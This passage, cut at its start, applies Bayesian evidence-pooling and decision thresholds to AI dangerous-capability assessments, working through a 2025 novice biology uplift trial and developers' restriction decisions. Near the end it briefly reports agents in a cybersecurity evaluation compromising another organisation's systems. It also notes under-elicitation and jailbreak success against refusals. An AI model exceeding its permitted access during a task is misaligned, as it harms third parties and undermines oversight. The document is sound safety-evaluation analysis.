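Both sets of odds include the prior, but it counts only once because the weights add up to one. For the same reason, pooling an opinion with a copy of itself changes nothing. In the trend-and-test example, each source alone gives odds of 0.44, so the pooled odds are 0.44 whatever the weights. This is a probability of 31%, much closer to the correct 28% than the 16% that multiplying gives.

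The weights matter when the sources disagree. With equal weights, pooling one reassuring and one worrying source gives 62%, when the correct figure is 57%. Pooling two worrying sources gives 86% instead of 91%. In every combination, pooling comes closer to the correct figure than multiplying the stand-alone ratios does, but it wouldn't if the sources were independent.

Engineers use a version of this method, covariance intersection, to combine estimates from sensors whose errors may be correlated. For two estimates of one quantity, with variances P₁ and P₂, the combined variance P satisfies

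1/P = w/P₁ + (1 − w)/P₂

*Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives the example of two estimates that each have a variance of 1. If their errors were independent, the combined variance would be 0.5. Covariance intersection leaves it at 1, the same as for either estimate alone. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), this protects against overconfidence whatever the true correlation between the errors. However, *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) states the guarantee only when neither original estimate's error is understated.

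Forecasters often understate their errors. *Arithmetic Average Density Fusion* (2021) also points out that the combined variance from covariance intersection ignores any disagreement between the estimates. Suppose one forecast puts a model's time horizon at 5 hours and another at 80, each with a standard error of one doubling. With equal weights, covariance intersection gives 20 hours with a standard error of one doubling, the same result as if both forecasters had said 20. Averaging the two distributions instead gives a standard deviation of about 2.2 doublings, which better reflects how far apart the forecasts are.

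### The cost of overcorrecting

Covariance intersection treats its sources as completely correlated, as *State Estimation* (2026) notes, so it can't use any independent information they contain. Discarding that information can make a probably dangerous model look probably safe. Suppose two independent tests each have a likelihood ratio of 9 for a positive result, and both are positive for a model with a 2% prior probability of being dangerous. The correct combined ratio is 81, which raises that probability to 62%. Logarithmic pooling uses a ratio of 9, which raises it to only 16%.

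Shao and colleagues measured this cost for a common rule, counting each source once. In their simulated cases, two sources each give three reports about a yes-or-no question. The table shows the average squared error in the final probability, compared with the exact answer:

| Correlation within a source | Count every report | Count each source's first report | Count each source's majority view |
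|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| 0.3 | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| 0.6 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.3, an assessor who kept only the first report from each source would do worse than one who ignored the correlation. Taking the majority view of each source's three reports worked better because it used all of them.

The same caution applies if an assessor asks a language model to weigh the evidence. Shao and colleagues told models how the simulated reports were generated, including the correlation. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol already gave nearly exact answers. When told to count each source once, both followed the rule in all 744 cases with zero correlation, and their average squared error rose by 0.044. An instruction to avoid double counting can make a model less accurate if it was already allowing for the overlap.

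### Reporting a range

An assessor who doesn't know the dependence can calculate the posterior for every plausible amount of it. In the trend-and-test example, each source is reassuring for 40% of capable models and 90% of the others. From these figures alone, both could be reassuring for anything from 0% to 40% of capable models, and for 80% to 90% of the others. The table shows how further assumptions narrow the range for H after two reassuring results:

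| Assumption | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Any dependence is possible | 0% | 33% |
| The sources agree at least as often as independent ones would, whether or not H is true | 15% | 33% |
| After a reassuring trend, the test is negative for 60% to 95% of capable models and 90% to 97% of the others | 22% | 32% |

The highest figure in the first row is above the 31% from logarithmic pooling, so pooling isn't a guaranteed worst case for a yes-or-no claim. The range in the first row is also too wide to be much use. The range in the third is narrower because it includes judgements about the test, and an assessor should publish the reasons for them. Otherwise, a developer could choose assumptions that keep the whole range below a convenient figure.

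The assessor can also reduce the range to one number by averaging over how much the sources might overlap. Weng and Djurić (2013), in *A Bayesian Approach to Data Fusion in Sensor Networks*, put a prior distribution on the unknown correlation, and in their simulations this worked better than covariance intersection. For a yes-or-no claim, the assessor should average probabilities, not likelihood ratios, as with uncertain error rates. If the sources are equally likely to be independent or to overlap as much as in the example, the average chance of two reassuring results is 25% if H is true and 83.25% if it is false, and the posterior probability of H is 23%. That figure depends on the even split, which a reader might not accept, so the assessor should report the range beside it.

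Dependence between the claims in a safety case can either increase or reduce doubt about its conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) starts with confidence in the claims that rest directly on evidence and works up to the main claim of a safety case about cyber misuse. Its methods assume that the supporting claims together establish the claim above them. If a conclusion needs two claims that each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is between 10% and 20%, and lowest if they always fail together. If either claim is enough, as in Google DeepMind's argument about scheming, the chance that both are wrong is between 0% and 10%, and highest if they always fail together.

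When the range is wide, the assessor could gain a lot by measuring the dependence. In the trend-and-test example, the assessor would learn most by testing models that are known to be capable but that the trend had suggested were not. If the test missed 17 out of 20 of them, the assessor could directly estimate the miss rate of 0.85 that the correct calculation needs.

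## A worked case: does AI help novices do laboratory biology?

The examples so far have mostly used invented numbers. A trial from the summer of 2025 provides real ones on whether AI helps people without laboratory training do biological work that someone could misuse.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which Active Site, a research nonprofit, randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus, and the staff who judged their work did not know who had used AI. The main measure was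 whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

H is the hypothesis that the AI models of mid-2025 double a novice's chance of completing the core tasks. The alternative is that they make no difference. The true effect could lie between these two values or outside them, but comparing two exact values keeps the arithmetic simple.

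### What people knew before the trial

Much of the concern about AI and biology came from written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and 172 of them need images. Experts answered 21.1% of the other 107 correctly, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to an account by one of the trial's researchers (METR, 2026).

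*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* shows how much weight forecasters gave this test before they knew that result. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the test. The median respondent expected AI to do so only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 already matched such a team.

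An assessor who learns of o3's score can therefore move from the experts' 0.3% to their 1.5%. The 1.5% already accounts for the score, so applying the same fivefold increase in odds again would count the score twice and give 7%. Neither 0.3% nor 1.5% is a prior for H, because both are forecasts of harm, not of what AI enables a novice to do.

Earlier experiments are closer to H. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists studies that compared people's performance with and without AI. Among those published before the trial, the reported ratios ran from 0.94 to 2.5. But these studies scored written plans and research answers, and several had ten or fewer people or teams in each group.

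Forecasts of the trial itself are the best basis for a prior. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before showing them the results. The table gives median forecasts for completing the core tasks:

| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 |
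| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Turning these forecasts of success rates into a prior for H requires an assumption about how uncertain the forecasters were. Suppose, for illustration, that their uncertainty about the ratio follows a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on the ratio in the table, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The height of the curve at a ratio of 2, divided by its height at 1, gives the prior odds of doubling against no effect. These odds are 3.6 for the whole panel, a probability of 78%. The probability is 72% for the superforecasters and 46% for the virologists. A wider curve would bring all three closer to 50%. Priors of 80% and 50% therefore roughly cover the range of opinion.

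The panel had probably heard about o3's score, which had been public for months when Active Site approached the institute in August 2025, so raising the 80% further because models do well on the Virology Capabilities Test would count that score twice. The trial isn't entirely separate from the test either, because Hong and colleagues used the test, among other benchmarks, to choose which models to include.

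### The likelihood ratio from the completion counts

Let p be the success rate without AI, and k the factor by which AI multiplies it. The probability of the observed counts is proportional to

p⁵(1 − p)⁷¹ × (kp)⁴(1 − kp)⁷³

If AI has no effect, the best-fitting success rate is 9/153, or 5.9%, with or without AI. If AI doubles success, the best-fitting rates are 3.9% without AI and 7.8% with it. The observed counts are 0.39 times as probable if AI doubles success as they are if it has no effect. This likelihood ratio lowers a 50% prior probability of doubling to 28%, and an 80% prior to 61%.

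This calculation lets each hypothesis choose the baseline rate that suits it best. An assessor who instead averages over all possible baselines, treating them as equally likely beforehand, gets a ratio of about 0.25, and posteriors of 20% and 50%. The answer depends on the baseline because nobody knows it well. If the assessor did know it, the four successes in the AI group would mean very different things:

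| True success rate without AI | Successes expected among 77 if AI doubles it | Likelihood ratio for doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 7.7 | 0.31 |
| 6.6% | 10.1 | 0.08 |
| 8% | 12.3 | 0.02 |

The AI group's four successes slightly favor doubling if the baseline is 3%, but nearly rule it out if the baseline is 8%. The internet group's five successes are compatible with any of these baselines, so a larger control group would have made the AI group's result more informative.

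The trial gave much stronger evidence against large effects. If H were the claim that AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed, the best-fit likelihood ratio would be 0.026, which would lower a prior of 50% to about 3% and a prior of 80% to 9%.

### The likelihood ratio from the modelled estimate

Because only nine people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a hierarchical model to the results of all five tasks, after seeing the data. It estimates that AI multiplies success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On a logarithmic scale, that interval implies a standard error of about 0.32. Treating the estimate as normal on that scale gives

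likelihood ratio = exp{[(ln 1.42)² − (ln 2 − ln 1.42)²] / (2 × 0.32²)} ≈ 1.03

The result is close to 1 because 1.42 is almost exactly the square root of 2, which is halfway between no effect and doubling on this scale. Rounding the estimate to 1.4 changes the result to 0.93, and centring the curve on the middle of the interval changes it to 0.90. None of these results would move a prior of 50% by more than three percentage points.

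| Evidence | Hypothesis compared with no effect | Likelihood ratio | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion counts | AI doubles completion of the core tasks | 0.39 | 28% | 61% |
| Modelled estimate | AI doubles success on a typical task | 1.03 | 51% | 80% |

The estimate is more informative than the second row suggests, because that row compares only a doubling with no effect and leaves out the possibility that the estimate supports best, which is that AI raises success by a factor of 1.4. The estimate is about 1.8 times as probable if that is true as it is if AI has no effect. An assessor who began with equal probabilities for no effect, a factor of 1.4 and a doubling would end at about 26%, 47% and 27%.

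Using the model's output this way also involves some mild double counting. The estimate is already a posterior, because Hong and colleagues gave the model weak priors to keep its values in a reasonable range. An assessor who multiplies it by their own prior is therefore counting two priors. The main measure had only nine completions, so even weak priors may have had some influence on the estimate.

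### Why the two ratios can't be multiplied

The rows of the table measure different things. If success on each core task were independent, doubling the success rate on all three would make a novice eight times as likely to complete the sequence, while a 26% relative increase on each would double the completion rate. AI cannot double the success rate on every task, because 55% of the internet group completed one of the core tasks, and doubling that rate would exceed 100%.

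Both figures also come from the same people. The model's data include the successes and failures behind the nine completions, so the counts and the estimate would be dependent even if they concerned the same hypothesis. The model's estimate for the core sequence does concern the same hypothesis as the counts. It is a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, which gives a likelihood ratio for doubling of about 0.6. Multiplying that by the 0.39 from the raw counts would lower a prior of 50% to about 19%, but it would count the shared data twice, so an assessor should use only one of the two. The counts need fewer assumptions, while the model uses more of the data by assuming that results on one task are evidence about the others.

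Counting stages makes the overlap worse. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 stages, and a larger share of the AI group got through 21 of them. If the stages were independent and AI had no effect, the chance of at least 21 favourable results would be about 1 in 180,000. But participants had to pass the earlier stages of a task to reach the later ones, and the same people worked on every task, so a few capable people who happened to be in the AI group could put it ahead at most stages. When the team analysed how far each participant got on each task, they estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people to progress. That is decent evidence of some help, but much weaker than the count of stages suggests.

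### A test that lost its sensitivity

An assessor could easily have heard only that the trial found "no significant difference". When the test is a trial, a positive result is a statistically significant one, and the sensitivity is the trial's statistical power.

Hong and colleagues planned for a power of 90%, assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, slightly more than a doubling. With a false-positive rate of 5%, a negative result would then have had a likelihood ratio of 0.10/0.95, or about 0.11, and would have lowered a prior of 80% to 30%. But the tasks proved much harder than expected. At the internet group's actual success rate, the team calculated a power of only 36% to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which at such low rates is nearly a doubling of the success rate. That raises the likelihood ratio of a negative result to 0.64/0.95,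 or about 0.67, so a prior of 80% falls only to 73%.

The same design thus went from a good test to something like the invented Test A, though the number of participants didn't change. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* shows the weakness. With about 76 people in each group and 6% succeeding, one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

The counts gave a stronger ratio, 0.39, than the verdict "negative" does, because a trial can fail to reach significance even when the AI group is well ahead, and here the AI group was slightly behind. An assessor who has the counts should use them and ignore the verdict, since using both would again count the same people twice.

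### How many participants would have been enough

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that studies of whether AI gives dangerous help should be designed to avoid false negatives, because missing a real danger is worse than a false alarm. They recommend choosing the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a fivefold increase, and recruiting enough people to have at least a 95% chance of detecting it at a significance level of 5%.

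For success rates p₁ without AI and p₂ with it, and a one-sided test like the trial's, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.645s are the points on the normal curve for a 5% false-positive rate and a 5% miss rate. The table applies the formula to the success rate that the team planned for and the one it observed:

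| Success rate without AI | Effect to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 18.8% (planned) | Doubling | 120 |
| 6.6% (observed) | Fivefold increase | 45 |
| 6.6% (observed) | Doubling | 440 |
| 6.6% (observed) | Increase by a factor of 1.4 | 2,270 |

By this standard, the trial was large enough to detect a fivefold effect but far too small to detect a doubling. With 440 people per group, a negative result would have had a likelihood ratio of 0.053 for a doubling, the same as in the invented Test B, and would have lowered the probability of a doubling from a prior of 80% to 17%.

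METR puts the cost of the actual trial at $1.9 million. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with 880 people would cost about $11 million, though the true figure would probably be lower because most of the costs are fixed. A cheaper option is to choose an outcome that more people achieve. Active Site notes that success on single tasks was often closer to 50%, where differences are easier to detect, but single tasks are a less direct measure of whether somebody could complete the whole sequence.

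Vaccaro and colleagues also advise against reporting a null result as "no significant difference". They prefer an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude every effect large enough to matter. The observed ratio of completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. An equivalence test at the 5% level uses the narrower 90% interval, whose upper end is about 2.2 on a normal approximation. The trial therefore rules out a fivefold increase in the completion rate but narrowly fails to rule out a doubling. Developers would have to name the smallest effect that matters in advance, because otherwise they could pick one just above the interval.

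### What the trial implies for 2026 models

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and METR counted four launches of new frontier models during the trial's eight weeks. No randomised laboratory trial of 2026 models has appeared. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still relies on this trial for the effect of AI on novices' laboratory work.

An assessor can treat the trial as evidence about a new model's predecessor. Under the invented figures used earlier, a new model has a 95% chance of having the capability if its predecessor had it and a 30% chance if not. The posteriors of 28% and 61% for mid-2025 models then become priors of 48% and 70% for a 2026 model. The reassurance from a weak negative result therefore fades quickly, and most of what remains depends on the 30% figure, which the assessor can't get from the trial.

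Newer benchmarks suggest greater capability. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks that combine biology with software, found that leading models match or exceed human experts. In a separate check, a model wrote and ran a procedure that worked on a laboratory robot. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a 2026 study of computer-based tasks in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The trial gives a reason to treat such results as weaker evidence of help in the laboratory than many people would have before it, because its models also excelled on paper and it still didn't find a doubling. A robot that carries out the physical steps would weaken that reason, since novices found those steps hard.

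Taking the 2025 trial's results into account, the forecasters expected little change. They put the AI group's success rate at 7% if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because the institute's panels have often underestimated progress on benchmarks.

Respondents' views on epidemics moved less than their views on the laboratory. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, Parry and colleagues found that 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The smaller shift seems reasonable because the trial tested one route to harm, by untrained people working alone. It provides much less evidence about what AI does for a trained biologist.

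The trial may also understate what AI can do for a novice. Participants had four hours of training in AI use, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for the models to examine. METR points out that such a trial measures a model's capability together with people's skill in using it, and that skill may improve over months. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier users did better on the one task with enough successes to check. If H concerns a novice who has practised with AI for a year, the trial's sensitivity is below 36%, but nobody has measured how far below.

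METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks developers use between trials still measure what people think they do. Even another small trial could be informative if AI now helps a lot. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a repeat in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeed. With groups of the same size, that would be about 19 of 77 against 4 of 76. Those counts are 85 times as probable if AI doubles success as if it has no effect, so they would raise a 50% prior on doubling to 99%.

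## From probability to decision

After updating on the completion counts in the biology trial, one assessor would assign a probability of 28% and another 61%. Neither probability is enough for a developer to decide whether to restrict a model, because the decision also depends on the loss each possible mistake would cause. The probabilities and losses below are illustrative unless a source is named.

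### The loss ratio and the decision threshold

Suppose a developer must either release a model or restrict it. Releasing it is a mistake if H is true, and restricting it is a mistake if H is false. The loss ratio, L, is the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of restricting a safe one. If an unnecessary restriction costs 1, then

expected cost of releasing = P(H) × L

expected cost of restricting = P(not-H) × 1

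Restricting is cheaper when P(H) × L is greater than P(not-H), which means when

odds of H > 1/L

With L = 100, the threshold is odds of 1 to 100, or a probability of about 1%. The developer should therefore restrict even a model that is 98% likely to be safe. Both assessors of the biology trial would restrict at any L above 2.6, so their disagreement about the probability would rarely affect the decision.

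A negative result permits release only if it brings the odds below the threshold, which requires

LR− < 1 / (L × prior odds)

The table shows what this means for L = 100 and a specificity of 0.95:

| Prior | LR− must be below | Sensitivity must exceed about |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.49 | 53% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 91% |
| 50% | 0.01 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.0011 | 99.9% |

Kaur derives the same condition and calculates how many prompts it requires. A regulator with L = 100 initially considers two rates of harm equally likely, one of them half the other. To permit release, the regulator needs 915 clean prompts if the higher rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000. If the regulator initially gave the higher rate a probability of 10% instead of 50%, 478 clean prompts would be enough at 1 in 100.

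### When a test can change the decision

A test helps with a decision only if at least one of its results would lead the developer to act differently. The idea comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derived two probabilities, a "testing" threshold and a "test-treatment" threshold. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability of disease is below the testing threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the test-treatment threshold. Between the two, the doctor should test and act on the result. For an AI model, restriction takes the place of treatment.

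Take the invented Test A, with an LR+ of 8 and an LR− of 0.63, and let L be 100. A positive leads to restriction only if 8 times the prior odds exceeds 0.01, so the prior must be above about 0.1%. A negative leads to release only if 0.63 times the prior odds is below 0.01, so the prior must be below about 1.6%. Outside that range, the developer would do the same thing whatever the result, and Test A has no value for this decision. The range moves with the loss ratio, and it is wider for the more accurate Test B:

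| Loss ratio | Priors at which Test A can matter | Priors at which Test B can matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% to 61% | 5% to 95% |
| 10 | 1.2% to 14% | 0.5% to 66% |
| 100 | 0.12% to 1.6% | 0.05% to 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% to 0.16% | 0.005% to 1.9% |

The invented panel, predecessor and trend gave priors of 30%, 69% and 84%. With L = 100, a negative result on either test would not justify release at any of those priors.

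Inside the range, the value of a test is the expected cost that it saves. A developer who restricts after a positive and releases after a negative has an expected cost of

P(H) × (1 − sensitivity) × L + P(not-H) × (1 − specificity)

At a prior of 1% and L = 100, the cheapest choice without a test is to restrict, at an expected cost of 0.99. Test A lowers the cost to 0.65, a saving of 0.34. The table gives the saving at other priors, as a multiple of the cost of an unnecessary restriction:

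| Prior | Value of Test A | Value of Test B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5% | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| 1% | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 |

Pauker and Kassirer also allowed for the risks of the test itself. AI evaluations take time and money, and some are dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that agents running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym compromised another organisation's systems. If the costs and risks of Test A came to 0.1, the range of probabilities in which it would be worth running would shrink to between 0.37% and 1.4%.

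A test that can't change the decision on its own may change it when combined with others. At a prior of 5%, one negative on Test A would not justify release, but four independent negatives would. The developer would need four different methods, since repeated runs of one test are seldom independent.

### Who bears the losses, and what safeguards change

A company bears most of the loss from delaying its own product but only part of the damage if someone misuses it. Its loss ratio may therefore be much lower than the public's. Suppose a company with L = 10 and a regulator with L = 100 both put H at 5% and then see a negative result on Test A. The company would release the model and the regulator would restrict it, although they agree on every probability. If neither states its loss ratio, they may waste time arguing about the test.

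For a true catastrophe, L can be so large that the rule forbids releasing anything. With L at one million, the odds of H would have to be below one in a million, and no evaluation with uncertain error rates could bring them that low from an ordinary prior. This is a real difficulty if developers can only release or restrict a model, but they usually have other options.

Suppose a developer can add safeguards that prevent 90% of the harm but inconvenience legitimate users, which adds a loss of 0.1. If p is the probability of H and L is 100, the expected losses are 100p for an open release, 10p + 0.1 for a release with safeguards and 1 − p for withholding the model. Open release has the lowest expected loss when p is below 0.11%, and withholding has the lowest when p is above 8.2%. Between those values, the developer should release the model with safeguards. A test that couldn't justify an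 open release might still help the developer choose between safeguards and withholding.

A company can lift a restriction after further tests, but it can't recall model weights that people have already downloaded. This raises the loss ratio for an open-weight release.

### The safety margin in the EU code

The EU code requires companies to include a safety margin, but it doesn't specify the margin's size or require an explicit loss ratio. Under Measure 4.1, in the text that Zacherl reproduces, companies decide what level of risk they will accept, usually by defining tiers of capability, and then include a margin when they judge a model against those tiers. The margin must account for the chance that safeguards fail and for changes in the sources of risk, such as capability gains after the assessment. It must also allow for limits in the assessment itself, such as under-elicitation and the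 historical accuracy of similar assessments.

A company could set the margin from its own record. Suppose a tier begins at a score of 50% on a set of tasks, and outsiders eventually got earlier models to score an average of 8 points higher than the company had, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If those gaps follow a normal distribution, a margin of 8 + 1.645 × 5, or about 16 points, would cover 95% of models. The company would then treat any model that scored 34% or more as having reached the tier.

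A 95% margin is still too small for L = 100. With no other information, a model that scored 34% would have a 5% chance of being at the tier, which is above the threshold of about 1%. The company would need a margin of about 20 points.

Historical accuracy is harder to use because the record is short. Suppose a company has cleared 20 similar models and nobody has since found a mistake. If every error rate was equally plausible at the start, the chance that the next clearance is wrong is 1 in 22, or 4.5%. Getting that chance below 1% would take at least 99 clearances without an error. Some errors may also stay hidden because nobody has tried to elicit the capability since.

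If the assessor has already lowered the test's sensitivity to allow for under-elicitation, adding a margin for under-elicitation counts the same doubt twice. An assessor who also picks a high prior and a high loss ratio L to be safe may end up restricting models for reasons that nobody can trace. It is clearer to put doubts about the test into the error rates and concern about the consequences into L.

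### When developers restrict a model without proof

Developers have applied stronger safeguards several times without concluding that H was true. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) explains why the company treated that system as "High" in biology and chemistry. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks, this level means a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence of this, and the test results were mixed. The system did no better than earlier models on 350 questions about virology. But when SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave it ten hard questions that required extensive literature searches, it answered four, while OpenAI's o3 had averaged 1.5.

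OpenAI's reason was that its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and several small gains could together take a model over it. This is similar to basing the new model's prior on its predecessor's posterior. A developer that looked only for a large jump between successive models could miss when a series of small gains crossed the threshold.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports results on three cybersecurity evaluations for which OpenAI had set "canary" thresholds. The evaluations cover skill at finding and exploiting flaws, consistency, and the ability to carry out a complete operation. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three thresholds. OpenAI considers passing them necessary but not sufficient for the High level, so it could not be certain that the model had reached that level, but it could no longer rule it out.

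If passing is necessary, the canaries have a sensitivity of 100%, and failing any one of them rules out H. Passing them may be only weak evidence for H. If half of the models below the High level would also pass, LR+ is 2. However, the ChatGPT agent card describes OpenAI's evaluations as a lower bound on capability, so a capable model could still fail a canary because of weak elicitation.

Small differences in score may also decide whether a model passes a canary. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex not consistent enough for the High level. On its consistency benchmark, that model scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. GPT-5.3-Codex made three attempts at each of 34 tasks, so the gap is about three attempts in 102. If the threshold lay between the two scores, chance could easily explain why only one model passed.

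When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold in biology, it deliberately favours false positives over false negatives. It counts refusals as successes, so that a model can't appear incapable merely because it refused. This raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, which is reasonable if missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm.

In August 2026, OpenAI took precautions at a higher level, "Critical" in cybersecurity. This level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out this level for Astra, a then-unreleased model. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did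 not yet meet stricter security controls.

By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had a perfect score on a public benchmark, ExploitBench, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination and built another benchmark from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. In tests led by experts, the model also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. This later evidence supported the precaution, but one case can't show how often such precautions are necessary.

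OpenAI still planned to release Astra, because it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. Under the invented losses above, withholding the model would have been the better choice at a probability of H close to 100%. If withholding it instead caused a loss of 1 even when H is true, since people who defend computer systems would lose a useful tool, then with L = 100 a release with safeguards would be better only if the safeguards prevented more than 99% of the harm. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for cyber help. Classifiers, monitoring and limits on access add further protection, but nobody can calculate the combined protection without knowing how often these layers fail on the same attack.

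Anthropic's 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4 put the burden of proof on showing that the model did not need stronger protections. Its policy at the time required them unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below a capability threshold. Opus 4 had done clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on key evaluations, and Anthropic could not rule out that it needed the ASL-3 standard, which was designed to protect against sophisticated non-state attackers. The company therefore applied the standard without having determined that it was necessary.

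These decisions are consistent with a high loss ratio, but neither company's stated reasons include a posterior or a value of L. Without a number, "cannot rule out" could describe a probability of 0.5% or one of 40%. With L = 100, an open release would be acceptable at 0.5% but not at 40%. An imperfect test almost never brings the probability to zero, so a developer that uses this wording should say how low the probability must be before it considers H ruled out.

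### Methods that need no full prior

An assessor who doesn't want to choose a prior can report which rates of harm the results exclude. If n independent trials produce no harm, the exact 95% upper limit on the rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A tester needs 299 trials without a failure to bring the limit below 1 in 100, 2,995 to bring it below 1 in 1,000, and 29,956 to bring it below 1 in 10,000. The method still works if a trial fails. One failure in 520 trials gives a limit of about 0.9%, compared with 0.57% for none.

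The 95% describes the method, not the probability that a particular model is safe. Suppose 90 of 100 models cause harm on exactly 1% of prompts and the other ten never do. After 299 prompts each, about 4.5 of the harmful models and all ten of the harmless ones will have clean results. About 31% of the models that pass are therefore harmful, even though the test clears only 5% of the harmful ones. To estimate how many approved models are dangerous, a regulator also needs to know how common dangerous models are among those tested.

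*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, treats the problem as a one-sided hypothesis test. The tester chooses a safety threshold for the success rate and checks whether there are few enough successes to conclude that the true rate is below that threshold. The paper applied this test to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results had too few trials to support the accompanying policy claims.

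The paper also derives a sequential version, in which the tester checks each result as it arrives and stops once the evidence is clear enough. When the capability is absent, this needs up to 40% fewer trials on average. The method, called a sequential probability ratio test, tracks the likelihood ratio. Suppose a tester compares a harm rate of 1% with one of 0.1% and accepts a 5% chance of error in each direction. Each clean trial multiplies the ratio by 0.991, and the tester can clear the model once the ratio falls below 0.05/0.95, after 326 clean trials. A single failure multiplies the ratio by 10, and the tester then needs about 254 more clean trials to offset it. A Bayesian would track the same ratio but stop at a point set by the prior and L.

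Testing more capabilities raises the chance of wrongly clearing at least one. If a model has 20 dangerous capabilities, each exactly at its threshold, and each is tested independently with a 5% chance of being wrongly cleared, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 64%. A Bonferroni correction, one of two corrections the paper derives, divides the 5% by 20. At a threshold of 1 in 100, the tester then needs 597 clean trials for each capability instead of 299. The number of capabilities also matters in a Bayesian analysis. If each of 20 capabilities has an independent 1% chance of being present after testing, the chance that the model has at least one is 18%.

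Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability, lies between these approaches and a full prior. The assessor commits to only a few statements about the rate of harm, then calculates the worst posterior compatible with them. For example, let H be the hypothesis that the rate is at least 1 in 100. The assessor gives H a probability of 20% and is 50% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, without specifying the distribution any further.

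For a clean run, the worst case is that every dangerous model is only just dangerous, because such models pass most often. For the same reason, the models that the assessor trusts should have a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, and the remaining 30% should be just below the threshold for H. After n clean trials, the highest possible probability of H is

0.2 × 0.99ⁿ / (0.5 × 0.99ⁿ + 0.5 × 0.9999ⁿ)

With 520 clean trials, the probability is 0.2%, low enough for release at L = 100. If the assessor were only 5% confident that the rate was no higher than 1 in 10,000, the probability would be 2.0%, which is too high. If both rates were ten times lower and the confidence were 50%, the same 520 trials would lower the probability only from 20% to 15%.

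In the worst case, an assessor who states no prior belief about very low rates learns nothing from the test, because a safe model just below the threshold passes about as often as a dangerous model just above it. The method therefore still depends on prior knowledge, but assessors only need to state the beliefs they can defend.

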